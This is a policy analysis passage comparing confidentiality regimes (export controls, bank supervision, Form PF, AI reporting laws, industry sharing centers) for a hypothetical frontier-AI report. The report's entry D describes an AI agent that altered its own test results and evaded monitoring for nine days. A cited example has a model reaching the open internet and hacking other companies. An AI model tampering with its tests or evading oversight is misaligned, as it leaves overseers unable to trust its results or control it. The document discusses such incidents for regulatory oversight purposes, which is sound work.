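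Controlling entries B and D would hinder safety work. Someone has to decide which of the unreviewed experiments need a human check and find out how an AI agent altered its test results without anyone noticing for nine days. If the engineer who best understood the monitoring system was a French citizen on a work visa, the company might have to wait for a license before showing her the incident report, and the agent's method of avoiding detection might still work in the meantime.

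Commerce could avoid most of this harm by exempting a developer's whole foreign workforce, as it did for Mythos 5 on June 26. But then the rule would no longer limit who inside the company could learn the figure. It would apply only to foreigners outside the company, whom the developer already has commercial reasons not to tell.

The rule also does not restrict disclosure among Americans in the United States. An American employee could give the speedup figure to an American investor, a friend at a rival American company or an American journalist there without making a deemed export. If the journalist published the figure, it would fall outside the EAR. The employee might be breaking a confidentiality agreement, but enforcing that is up to the company.

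Foreign spies can exploit the same gap by recruiting someone exempt from the deemed-export rule. An American who handed a controlled method to a Chinese intelligence officer would break export law, but the rule would not have limited that person's access beforehand. A company can limit access through its own technology control plan, by vetting everyone who can reach its most sensitive work and giving citizens access only to what their jobs require.

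## Confidential bank supervision and Form PF

Export controls limit whom a company may tell. Financial regulators instead require companies to give the government sensitive information, which the government keeps from the public. Bank examiners write confidential findings about each bank, and the bank may not reveal them either. The firms that manage hedge funds and other private funds file a confidential report called Form PF, but they may publish what they put in it. Some proposals for AI reporting borrow from these systems. Neither system would do much to keep a company's own figures secret, because neither normally stops a company from disclosing facts it gathered itself.

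### What examiners write down

Several federal agencies supervise American banks. The Federal Reserve oversees bank holding companies and some state banks, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) oversees national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and oversees many of the remaining state banks.

After an examination, supervisors send the bank a set of ratings and a report on its problems. They usually use the CAMELS system, which rates capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). If the examiners find a serious problem, they issue a "matter requiring attention", which the bank has to fix. If it doesn't, supervisors can take enforcement action, which may start with an informal agreement called a memorandum of understanding.

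A poor rating can raise a bank's deposit insurance premiums and borrowing costs and make it harder to get applications approved, as Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, noted in her speech *Modernizing supervision and regulation* (2026). So a bank has good reason to argue with its examiners, but it has to do so in private.

### Who owns the findings

Exam reports, ratings and supervisory letters are confidential supervisory information. The Federal Reserve's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020), in the Code of Federal Regulations, define the term as anything the Federal Reserve created or obtained while supervising, investigating or taking action against a bank, and anything derived from that material. If a bank's internal memo quotes an examiner's letter, that part of the memo is confidential too. All of this information "remains the property of the Board"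 (the Federal Reserve's governing board), even in the bank's own files.

The definition leaves out documents that a bank prepared for its own business purposes and keeps, as long as they don't contain the examiners' material. The Federal Reserve's copies are still confidential. A proposal by the OCC (2026) to rewrite its own rules gives the example of a business plan. The bank can share the copy on its own computers with anyone, but once it sends a copy to the OCC for supervisory purposes, the OCC's copy is confidential supervisory information.

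Under the OCC's proposal, a document that a bank prepares in response to an agency's supervision would not count as the bank's own business information. A bank that already tracked its deposits every week could publish the figures, but it might need permission to publish a special analysis of them that it produced because an examiner asked for one.

### The bank's duty of silence

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a bank supervised by the Federal Reserve may share the findings with its directors, officers and employees, and with those of its affiliates, when it has a business reason. It may also show them to its lawyers and auditors. Consultants and other service providers can see the findings if their work requires it and they agree in writing to keep them confidential, and the bank must keep a record of what it gives them. Almost anyone else, including investors, customers and journalists,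 needs permission from the Federal Reserve's top lawyer.

A bank that thinks its examiners are treating it unfairly isn't free to send the exam report to its senator. Senator Bill Hagerty has urged the agencies to let banks share such information with members of Congress in confidence, according to Dinsmore's *FDIC Moves to Modernize Confidential Information Disclosure Rules*.

Regulators can share more freely with one another. The Federal Reserve can give findings to the OCC, the FDIC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and state bank supervisors without waiting for a request. Other agencies, including the police, must explain in writing what information they need, why they can't get it elsewhere and what legal purpose it would serve, and must promise to keep it confidential.

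Every additional copy is another target for hackers. In 2026 the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the OCC promised to notify affected banks within 72 hours of discovering any material breach involving this information, unless the law prevented them.

### FOIA requests and lawsuits

FOIA's exemption 8 protects the government's copies. Courts have given two reasons for it. Publishing a bad report might start a run by depositors and bring down a bank that might otherwise have survived, and banks will cooperate more fully if they trust the agency to keep what they say confidential. The exemption covers anything "related to" an examination report, wording that a federal court in Washington said in 2014 "casts a wide net of non-disclosure". Officials still can't withhold a record automatically. Under the Federal Reserve's rules, they must foresee harm from releasing it, unless another law forbids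 disclosure.

In court, regulators can also claim the bank examination privilege, which protects their opinions and recommendations, and banks' responses to them, from disclosure. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held in 1992 that the privilege doesn't cover purely factual material and that a judge can override it for good cause. The privilege belongs to the regulator, so the bank can't waive it.

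A shareholder who sues a bank and wants its exam reports must therefore first ask the regulator. The Federal Reserve requires the shareholder to show a substantial need that outweighs confidentiality and to promise to seek a court order protecting the material. If a court subpoenas the bank instead, a bank officer must appear and "respectfully decline" to answer, even if a state judge orders an answer. The officer may answer only if the Federal Reserve gives permission or a federal court orders disclosure after giving the Federal Reserve a chance to object.

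### Penalties

The OCC warns in its current rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) that people who disclose its information without permission may face penalties under a criminal statute on theft of government property. The maximum is ten years in prison, or one year if the property is worth $1,000 or less, according to an OCC list of criminal offenses.

The threat of prosecution is weaker than it looks. After a 2020 Supreme Court decision on fraud, the Justice Department told an appeals court that confidential government information typically counts as property under the fraud laws only if it has economic value in the government's hands. It said a related analysis applies to the theft statute. An exam report is useful to a regulator for regulating, which may not count as economic value. The OCC has proposed removing the warning and wouldn't expect to refer leaks for prosecution "absent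 extraordinary circumstances", though it would keep its ordinary enforcement powers over banks.

Calling a regulator's findings government property may not make it a crime to leak them, which matters for anyone copying this system for another industry. Congress avoided this problem for nuclear security plans by making willful disclosure itself an offense.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served mainly technology and life sciences companies. Its parent tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as these companies deposited money from investors, largely in amounts above the federal insurance limit. The bank put most of the money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022.

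The Federal Reserve, which supervised both the bank and its parent, later published a very critical review of its own work. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers. It had breached its own long-term limits on interest rate risk on and off since 2017, but supervisors kept rating its handling of that risk as satisfactory. In November 2021 supervisors issued six findings about liquidity, the company's ability to repay depositors who withdraw their money. They still rated liquidity satisfactory the following August, after the company had begun failing its own stress tests. They then spent more than seven months drafting a memorandum of understanding.

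On March 8, 2023, the company announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss and needed to raise more capital. Customers withdrew over $40 billion on March 9, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on March 10. California's bank regulator closed the bank that day, before the Federal Reserve had delivered the memorandum.

Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve (2023) released more than two dozen of the bank's confidential documents with its review. They went back to 2017 and included a draft of the undelivered memorandum, dated the day the bank closed. The Federal Reserve said the "substantial public interest" outweighed the need for confidentiality. Because the bank had already closed, the release could not cause a run on it.

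The review attributes the failure to the bank's managers, weaker standards, and supervisors who kept collecting evidence and seeking consensus when they should have acted, not to secrecy. But secrecy kept outsiders from seeing how slowly the supervisors were moving. An investor could read about the securities losses in the company's published accounts, but couldn't learn that examiners had rated the bank's liquidity satisfactory despite finding basic problems with it.

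It is hard to know whether publishing the findings would have helped. If depositors had read the six liquidity findings in November 2021, some might have left. That would have been a much better time, because interest rates were still low and the bank could probably have sold securities without such large losses. But the bank's peers had about ten open findings each, and depositors, not knowing which findings were serious, might have run from some of those banks too.

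The released documents haven't settled what went wrong. Bowman thinks supervisors spread their attention over too many subjects and so missed or played down the severe financial risks. In March 2026 she called the collapse a failure of both supervision and bank management (Schroeder, *Fed's Bowman says new external review of Silicon Valley Bank failure underway*, 2026). An outside firm, Starling, is leading a new review (Federal Reserve, *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*). In a letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators suggested that the review might be an effort to shift blame from the deregulation that Bowman had voted for. People outside the Federal Reserve can now check both accounts against the examiners' letters.

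### Candor, runs and silenced banks

The argument that confidentiality encourages candor seems fairly strong. A banker who expects to read an answer in the newspaper will probably give examiners a more careful one, and examiners may soften their criticism if they think it could start a run. The argument is hard to test because nobody can compare today's examinations with ones that both sides expected to become public. Silicon Valley Bank is also a discouraging case, because examiners wrote some frank criticism under full confidentiality but took years to act on it.

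The argument about runs depends heavily on how banks work. Depositors can withdraw their money on short notice, and each has a reason to go first. Secrecy may prevent some runs, but it can't prevent all of them. Silicon Valley Bank's run was set off partly by the company's own public announcement. Of the two arguments for exemption 8, the one about candor carries over to AI, but the one about runs mostly doesn't, because a frontier developer has no depositors.

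Bowman's main complaint is that the rules keep banks from discussing matters they ought to discuss. She argued that banks can't always warn each other about new kinds of fraud if some of the data counts as confidential supervisory information, and that fear of criminal penalties discourages them from sharing what they know about cybersecurity. A bank should usually be free to share its own records of a fraud, because the definition excludes its own business documents. But an employee who isn't sure whether a document is excluded, and who has read the warning about prison, may still be afraid to share it. The OCC also found that the broad definition and the warning made banks reluctant to decide for themselves what the rule covers, or even to ask permission.

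Bowman also said that the limits can "shield abusive supervisory behaviors". She gave no examples, and the rules she was criticizing would make it hard for a bank to publish any. So the same secrecy can hide supervisors who are too lenient or too harsh.

The FDIC proposed looser rules in June 2026 and the OCC did so in August. Both would generally let banks share findings with affiliates, service providers and potential merger partners without asking each time, according to Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026). Some of the details of the OCC's version are worth knowing:

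- A bank could show findings to a candidate for a senior executive job, but only to one candidate at a time for each job.
- Merger partners could read the findings but couldn't mention them in the contract, because a deal that depended on a rating would put pressure on the examiners.
- Nonprofit groups could collect findings from many banks and publish anonymous totals.
- The OCC would normally release records that are at least 25 years old if someone requested them under FOIA.

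The OCC is also considering whether to let banks share findings with one another. It worries that banks might then pressure each other to disclose findings, which could make them less open with examiners. Most of these changes would help banks and their business partners. The public would get the anonymous totals, but would have to wait 25 years for records that could show a supervisor was too slow.

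### Who files Form PF

Regulators created Form PF after the 2008 financial crisis, during which they knew little about how much hedge funds had borrowed or from whom. Section 404 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to collect reports from private fund advisers. The reports were meant to protect investors and help regulators assess systemic risk, the risk that trouble at some firms will spread through the financial system. The SEC shares responsibility for part of the form with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

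Advisers registered with the SEC must file Form PF if they manage at least $150 million in private funds. They report information such as each fund's size, borrowing and performance. The largest advisers give more detail and in some cases report more often.

| Adviser | Size threshold | Regular report | Report after certain events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most filers | $150 million in private funds | Yearly, within 120 days | Within 60 days of the quarter's end, for private equity advisers |
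| Large private equity adviser | $2 billion in private equity funds | Yearly, within 120 days, with more detail | Within 60 days of the quarter's end |
| Large hedge fund adviser | $1.5 billion in hedge funds | Quarterly, within 60 days | Within 72 hours, for funds worth at least $500 million |
| Large liquidity fund adviser | $1 billion in liquidity and money market funds | Quarterly, within 15 days | None |

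The SEC added the event reports in 2023. A large hedge fund adviser must file one if, for example, a fund loses about 20% of its value within ten business days, or investors ask to withdraw more than half of its net assets. Private equity advisers report events that develop more slowly, such as investors voting to remove the people who run a fund.

The rules in the table are still changing. The SEC and CFTC adopted another set of amendments in February 2024 and gave advisers until March 2025 to comply, but have since postponed that date four times. The latest extension, the CFTC and SEC's *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers and Large Hedge Fund Advisers* (2026), lets advisers keep using the older version of the form until July 1, 2027. In April 2026 the agencies proposed raising the filing threshold significantly and dropping some reporting duties. They were still considering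 comments at the end of August.

### Who can see Form PF data

Congress wrote the confidentiality rules into the Investment Advisers Act. Nobody can use FOIA to get a Form PF filing, and the SEC can't be forced to disclose one, with a few exceptions. The SEC must give the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of senior regulators who watch for systemic risk, whatever the council considers necessary for assessing the risk from private funds. Other federal agencies and self-regulatory organizations (the industry bodies that police brokers and traders) can ask for filings for purposes within their jurisdiction, but the exceptions don't cover state regulators. A federal court can also order disclosure in a case the government brings.

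The SEC can't use the act to withhold the data from Congress, but Congress has to agree to keep it confidential. A committee could therefore study one fund's filing but couldn't read it out at a public hearing without breaking the agreement. Agencies that receive the data must protect it as strictly as the SEC does.

These duties fall on the government. The act doesn't stop an adviser from giving the same figures to its investors or a journalist, although other securities laws or its own contracts might. The filing also doesn't become the SEC's property, whereas an exam report belongs to the Federal Reserve.

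Every quarter the SEC publishes aggregate statistics from the filings, such as the number of private funds, their assets and their borrowing. It combines the filings so that readers can't identify individual funds. It must also report to Congress every year on how it has used the data.

### How well Form PF has worked

The filings give regulators information they didn't have in 2008, but the quality has been uneven. The 2024 amendments were meant partly to fix reporting errors and to make filings easier to compare across advisers and with other reports to regulators. The CFTC and SEC also wanted to know more about who owns private funds and what those funds are exposed to. AI developers would probably file even less consistent data, because they have no settled measures of automation.

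The two agencies acknowledge that, because of the delays, regulators won't have the extra information from the amendments if markets run into serious trouble before July 2027. They think the delays are still worthwhile, because advisers would otherwise pay to set up reporting that the new proposal might abolish.

SEC Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw criticized the previous extension, in 2025, saying that the SEC was buying "more time to write them out of existence", according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC and SEC Extend Form PF Compliance Deadline*. Chief Investment Officer's *SEC, CFTC Delay Hedge Fund Reporting Updates to 2027* reports that the Alternative Investment Management Association, an industry group, welcomed the 2026 extension. It also cites the law firm Morgan Lewis's view that the higher threshold would free a significant percentage of current filers from reporting.

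A confidential system may be especially easy to cut back in this way, because advisers know what each new question costs them, while the people who might benefit from the answers never see them. If regulators miss a danger because they stopped asking about it, the public might not find out until it causes harm. The SEC's annual report to Congress helps a little, but in it the agency is describing its own work.

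### The example report under each model

If an AI agency examined frontier developers the way the Federal Reserve examines banks, the developer could still disclose what is in the example report, because it wrote the report for its own managers. It could announce that research runs 2.5 times as fast or that 60% of experiments run without human review, but not that examiners thought the speedup was exaggerated or had ordered it to review more experiments. It could describe how an AI agent altered its own test results, but not that examiners had warned the developer about weak monitoring six months earlier. The public would probably want to know about that warning more than almost anything else in the file.

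If the agency had instead ordered the developer to measure its speedup for the first time, the result might be confidential even in the developer's own files. This is the only way the banking model could restrict a progress metric at its source, and it would mainly work on companies that hadn't already measured it themselves.

Under a rule modeled on Form PF, the developer would file entries A and B every quarter and might have 72 hours to report something like entry D. Officials would have to keep the filing confidential, but the developer could publish all of it, along with any complaints about the agency.

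Aggregate figures would be harder to publish for AI developers than for private funds. Thousands of funds report, so an average reveals little about any one of them, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. If three developers filed and the agency published an average speedup of 2.0, a developer with a speedup of 2.5 could work out that its two rivals averaged 1.75. If it also knew one rival's figure, it could calculate the other's exactly.

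## Confidential reporting on AI research automation

Several American laws and proposals call for frontier developers to report on their AI work in confidence, much as fund managers file Form PF. No federal law requires developers to report how much AI speeds up their research, and the California and New York laws don't either. California comes closest because it collects summaries of risk assessments that might mention the subject. The main proposals of 2026 would collect progress metrics directly, but they differ on whether companies could refuse and how much the public would learn.

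### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires "large frontier developers" to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Large frontier developers are companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year.

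The law doesn't require developers to report any progress metrics. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model helps someone make or release a weapon such as a biological or nuclear one, commits certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. A developer could write an honest summary that omits entry A, the speedup of 2.5 times, if its assessment didn't link the speedup to such a risk.

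The Office of Emergency Services must limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, the state's version of FOIA. An earlier draft would have required developers to disclose their internal-use assessments publicly. According to the California State Assembly, amendments replaced this requirement with confidential summaries and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that must send summaries.

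The office may send reports of safety incidents and reports from whistleblowers to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and national security. That provision doesn't mention the internal-use summaries, so a cautious lawyer at the office might hesitate to forward a worrying one to CAISI. The public won't get a digest of the summaries either, because the anonymized annual report that starts in 2027 covers only incidents. As with Form PF, though, the law doesn't stop a developer from publishing its own figures.

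Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Entry D, the agent that altered its own test results, might qualify, because the definition includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. But the deception must also show a materially greater catastrophic risk, which is hard to infer from altered test results. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, gives a more serious example. A model that OpenAI was using internally got onto the open internet and hacked other companies' systems, and neither SB 53 nor New York's law would have required OpenAI to disclose it.

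Supporters of the law see the same weaknesses. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) calls SB 53 a critical first step, but wants California to get enough information about serious incidents and to prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research. A state report recommended in November 2026 more incident reporting, transparency about automated AI research, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

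Legislators introduced two bills along these lines on December 7. AB 1 would place evaluators inside the companies and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk (Mowshowitz, *RTFB*, 2026). SB 27 would require independently verified monthly safety reports and limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving developers could devote to recursive self-improvement (Focal News, *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI*, 2026). Officials could hardly enforce that limit without knowing how each company divides its computing power, which Chan and colleagues rated among their most sensitive metrics.

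### New York and the European Union

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with the California law and a newer one in Illinois, all of which cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and its penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But as IFP points out, the RAISE Act doesn't require any disclosure specific to AI research automation, so New York has no specific right to entries A, B or C.

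The European Union collects more and has larger penalties. Under its AI Act, companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce the risks, and most of them do so by following a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign the code send a report on each model to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. US companies have signed it, according to OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal AI law (reprinted and annotated in Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that developers should consider. Because this is about what a model can do, a developer could report test scores and leave out how much faster its own researchers were working.

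Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect the trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain. They may share it with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to adequate confidentiality rules, so a report could lawfully be shared more widely than a California summary. Under the code, the public gets only summaries of the reports, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

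### ARI's quarterly filings

The most detailed American proposal is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). It would cover developers that have used at least 10^26 operations to train a model and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would file a confidential report on AI research automation every quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a material change. ARI modeled these reports on the SEC's 10-Q and 8-K, which public companies file quarterly and after important events, respectively. Investors can read those filings, but the developers' reports would go only to the government.

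Suppose a developer discovers on a Friday that a new system of agents has doubled the share of its research computing power that runs without human direction. The developer would have to file by the following Thursday, reporting the new figures and any safety measures the change had triggered under its own framework. But the blueprint doesn't define a material change, and a company might reasonably argue that steady growth of 10% a month never amounted to one.

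ARI wants the filings to rely on measures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work, with developers' own estimates only as a supplement. This is sensible because a company's computer logs are harder to fudge than its researchers' impressions. But computing power measures activity rather than the speed of research, since agents could use half of a company's chips on experiments that taught it very little. If entry A came from a staff survey, officials would have to rely on the least trustworthy part of the filing for the number they most wanted.

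Developers would also report how much of the AI's work people examine and whether that review is meaningful. ARI would ask whether people can step in before others build on the work, can properly check the amount of work produced, have the information they need, and have real control over the AI's decisions. The review in Entry B would be less meaningful if one engineer were approving the other 40% of experiments at a rate of one a minute.

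The agency would protect the filings with security suited to their sensitivity, and FOIA exemptions would protect trade secrets and proprietary information. Government-accredited outside auditors could examine a developer's records under the agency's authority. Developers would face penalties for knowingly false statements and for failing to keep the required records, but not for honest mistakes they corrected or for a truthful disclosure alone. These rules would give companies a good reason to be candid, although a filing could still lead to an examination or tighter reporting duties.

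Developers would have to publish summaries only for safety, evaluation and oversight, which ARI considers less commercially sensitive and more useful to the public. Chan and colleagues were more cautious, rating information about sabotage attempts and defects in AI-generated work as moderately to highly sensitive, partly because it could bring bad publicity. That is a weak reason to withhold it from the public. The agency would also publish an annual report combining the developers' filings.

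In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on ARI's disclosure framework in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, while a federal task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers. The framework is a blueprint rather than a bill. If Congress adopted it, the whole system would expire after nine years unless renewed.

### Bills in Congress

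The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act calls for the figures in the example report more directly than any other bill. Representatives George Whitesides (D) and Pat Harrigan (R) introduced it in August 2026. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides's office, presents it as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. PRIA's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* lists the bill as H.R. 10180, with the status "introduced" and no recorded votes.

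Developers can already agree to let the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test a model before release. Under a U.S. House bill, the *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), NIST could not sign such an agreement unless the developer promised to disclose, on request, how far it had used AI to develop the model. NIST could ask for a metric the company already keeps, an estimate of how much of this AI use had no human review, and the method behind the estimate. NIST would also have to test whether the model could do AI research autonomously.

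A developer could avoid all of this by not signing. *Congressman Pat Harrigan Co-Leads Bipartisan Bill to Track Self-Improving AI* (2026), from Harrigan's office, emphasizes that participation would stay voluntary. Developers may have less choice than that suggests, since the head of BIS has said that his bureau could restrict a model whose developer skipped voluntary testing. The bill has no penalties of its own, so if a developer broke its agreement, NIST's main remedy would probably be to end it.

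The bill has no confidentiality clause either. A developer would have to rely on exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, preferably with a written assurance of privacy from NIST. It doesn't limit which other agencies could see the figures, and it doesn't require NIST to publish anything. A company that tracks its own speedup would have more to hand over than one that doesn't, which gives companies a small reason not to track it.

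Two other bills would make reporting mandatory:

- **The AI Incident Reporting Act**, from June 2026, would require a report when a model has shown, "when unprompted", that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. Rep. Moran's office says that the bill protects sensitive information and lets agencies share reports with intelligence and law enforcement agencies. The word "unprompted" could exclude a great deal, because developers normally tell their agents to do research.
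- **The FRONTIER Act**, from July 2026, would require confidential summaries like California's, but for the Commerce Department, and incident reports within 72 hours. Like California, it would ask about catastrophic risks and not about speed.

Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists it as one of three serious frontier AI bills under discussion on December 4. The others were Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require a license to release an advanced model, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. These auditors might see progress metrics without any new law.

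### The case for publishing more

IFP thinks most of this information should be public. It wants developers to publish how quickly their models are improving, how often people review AI's work, how they divide their computing power, and what their researchers think. It accepts that some particularly sensitive information should go only to the government.

IFP argues that general technical findings, such as how extra computing power improves a model, are probably familiar to the leading companies in both the United States and China, so publishing them would not change who is ahead. It considers figures about a particular company more sensitive, but thinks the public interest in them is extraordinary and outweighs the commercial harm. It makes an exception for breakthroughs that foreign companies don't know about.

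The first part seems right, but it doesn't help with entry A, because rivals don't already know how fast a particular company's research is going. The case for publishing the speedup therefore depends on the second part. Outsiders could clearly use the data. IFP reports that Anthropic's own benchmarking suggests AI capabilities are now growing faster, while independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. Confidential filings might let a few officials work out who was right, but outside researchers would still have to guess.

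IFP doesn't want a law requiring companies to publish these metrics. It would mandate disclosures only about risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how models should behave, and would otherwise rely on employees and industry groups to encourage openness. This avoids most of the compelled-speech challenges a broader mandate would invite, but it leaves the collective action problem from the RAND report unsolved. The first company to publish would still help its rivals and attract regulators' attention, so the companies with the most alarming figures would have the strongest reason to wait.

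One compromise is to publish a redacted report and file the full one with a regulator. Khan suggests this for safety reports, since officials could then check whether a company had used "trade secrets" as an excuse to cut something embarrassing. She also warns that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, and that a duty to monitor it can't bind anyone until there is. For entry A, an official could confirm that the company had filed the same 2.5 it had redacted, but couldn't check whether that figure was correct without an agreed measure.

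### Where the example report would go

| Entry | SB 53 | ARI's blueprint | Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | IFP's approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Speedup of 2.5 times | In a summary, if a risk assessment discusses it | Quarterly filing, as a supplement if self-estimated | To NIST on request, if it concerns the model under test | Voluntary publication |
| B. 60% of experiments without human review | The same | Quarterly filing, and perhaps a public summary | To NIST on request | Voluntary publication |
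| C. New training method | Probably nowhere | Only the part that shows research automation | AI's part in developing it, on request | Perhaps the size of the gain, but not a secret breakthrough |
| D. Undetected tampering | Incident report, if serious enough | Incident report, and perhaps a public summary | Probably nowhere | Mandatory incident report, if it meets the definition |

The company keeps most of Entry C to itself, which is reasonable. Officials tracking automation need to know whether AI found the method, and possibly how much computing power it saves, but not how the method works. Leaving out those details would also make the agency's files less attractive to spies.

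### Publishing averages from three developers

If an agency publishes that three developers' speedups average 3.0, the figures must add up to 9. A developer that reported 2.0 then knows that its two rivals' figures add up to 7. If it learns from a new employee that one rival reported 2.5, it also knows that the other reported 4.5.

A foreign intelligence service with sources inside two of the companies could do the same calculation, using the published average to work out the third company's figure.

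The agency could publish something less exact. For each case, the table shows what the developer that reported 2.0 could work out about the remaining rival if it already knew that another rival had reported 2.5.

| What the agency publishes | What the developer learns about the last rival | What the public loses |
|---|---|---|
| The exact average, 3.0 | Its speedup is 4.5 | Nothing, apart from the individual figures |
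| A range: the average is between 2 and 4 | Its speedup is between 1.5 and 7.5 | Any change within the range |
| The exact average, a year late | Its speedup was 4.5 a year ago | Early warning |
| An alert that at least one developer has passed 4 | Its speedup is above 4 | How far above, and everything that happens below 4 |
| The change since last quarter, such as 10% | No exact figure | The actual level |

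Ranges protect companies fairly well, but the average could nearly double, from 2.1 to 3.9, without any change in what the public sees. And if the average has been rising slowly, a change in the published range from "2 to 4" to "4 to 8" would reveal that it is now close to 4.

Delay does the most harm when the information matters most. With a speedup of 3.0, a one-year delay would let developers do three years' worth of research, at the old pace, before the public saw the figure. Old averages would still help researchers study whether automation makes progress accelerate or level off, but they would be much less useful for emergency planning.

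Threshold alerts are the best of these for warning people, because the agency can issue one as soon as a filing arrives. But somebody has to choose the threshold in advance, and if it were a speedup of 4, a company close to it would be tempted to choose a way of measuring that gave 3.9. The public also couldn't tell a speedup of 4.1 from one of 40. Several thresholds, such as 4, 8 and 16, would fix much of that, though each would reveal a bit more about the leading company.

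Percentage changes show whether research is accelerating and make it difficult for rivals to work out any company's underlying figure. But without a starting level, a 10% rise could be from 1.1 to 1.21, which hardly matters, or from 10 to 11, where both levels would be alarming.

An agency could combine two of these, issuing alerts immediately and publishing the exact averages a year or two later. People would then get some warning at the time and later a full record, which they could use to check whether the agency had issued its alerts when it should have. But the averages would mean little unless the agency first made all three companies measure their speedups the same way.

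## Industry sharing centers as a channel for acceleration warnings

Companies send mandatory filings to regulators, but they also warn one another about threats, often through an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), which passes warnings among its members in confidence. An ISAC would suit some AI safety incidents, such as entry D of the example report, in which an agent altered its own test results. It would be much less suitable for entry A, the speedup figure, because the other members would be the sender's competitors and the law that protects companies when they share security flaws doesn't cover news of faster research.

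### From one bank's report to an alert

FS-ISAC, the financial sector's center, admits banks, insurers, exchanges, payment companies and some of their suppliers. Suppose criminals send a bank's employees emails that carry a new piece of malicious software. Under FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules*, the warning would travel roughly like this:

1. The bank, which FS-ISAC has already vetted and approved as a member, submits the senders' addresses and a sample of the software. A label limits who else may see them.
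2. FS-ISAC removes the bank's name.
3. Analysts compare the submission with other members' reports, and with information from governments and security companies.
4. FS-ISAC posts an alert on its members' platform, and other banks block the addresses.

Banks care about the second step because they don't want customers or rivals to know that criminals have targeted them. FS-ISAC also runs CERES, a forum for regulators, and the *CERES Operating Rules* promise subscribers that submissions "will pose no competitive threat". An Australian center, CI-ISAC (2026), forbids members to use what they learn through it for any competitive advantage.

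The labels come from the Traffic Light Protocol, which many security organizations use. The table shows the standard meanings and how a developer might apply them to entry D.

| Label | Who may receive the information | Possible use for entry D |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who receive it directly | How the agent avoided detection, while the flaw is still open |
| AMBER | People in the recipient's organization, and its clients, who need to know | Which monitoring software has the flaw |
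| GREEN | The wider community of peers and partners | The general technique, and how to check for it |
| CLEAR (formerly WHITE) | Anyone | The fact that it happened |

Centers adapt these rules. FS-ISAC bars members from passing RED or AMBER information outside the membership. Health-ISAC lets its members share GREEN information with partners such as law enforcement agencies and other ISACs, but not on social media or public websites.

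Sharing centers enforce labels mainly through their membership agreements. A member that ignores a label could lose its access or face a claim for breach of contract, but the agreement doesn't bind a journalist who obtains a document labeled RED.

### Legal protection for sharing

Companies used to say that fear of lawsuits kept them from sharing more. Congress responded with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators" (roughly, technical signs of an attack or a weakness) and "defensive measures" against them. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, companies may share both with one another and with the government for cybersecurity purposes, even if another law would otherwise forbid it. They must first remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat. Recipients must obey any lawful limits the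 sender sets, which gives a Traffic Light label some legal force.

The act also protects companies from several possible consequences of sharing:

- Courts must promptly dismiss lawsuits over sharing that follows the act's rules.
- Sharing this information with a competitor doesn't violate antitrust law.
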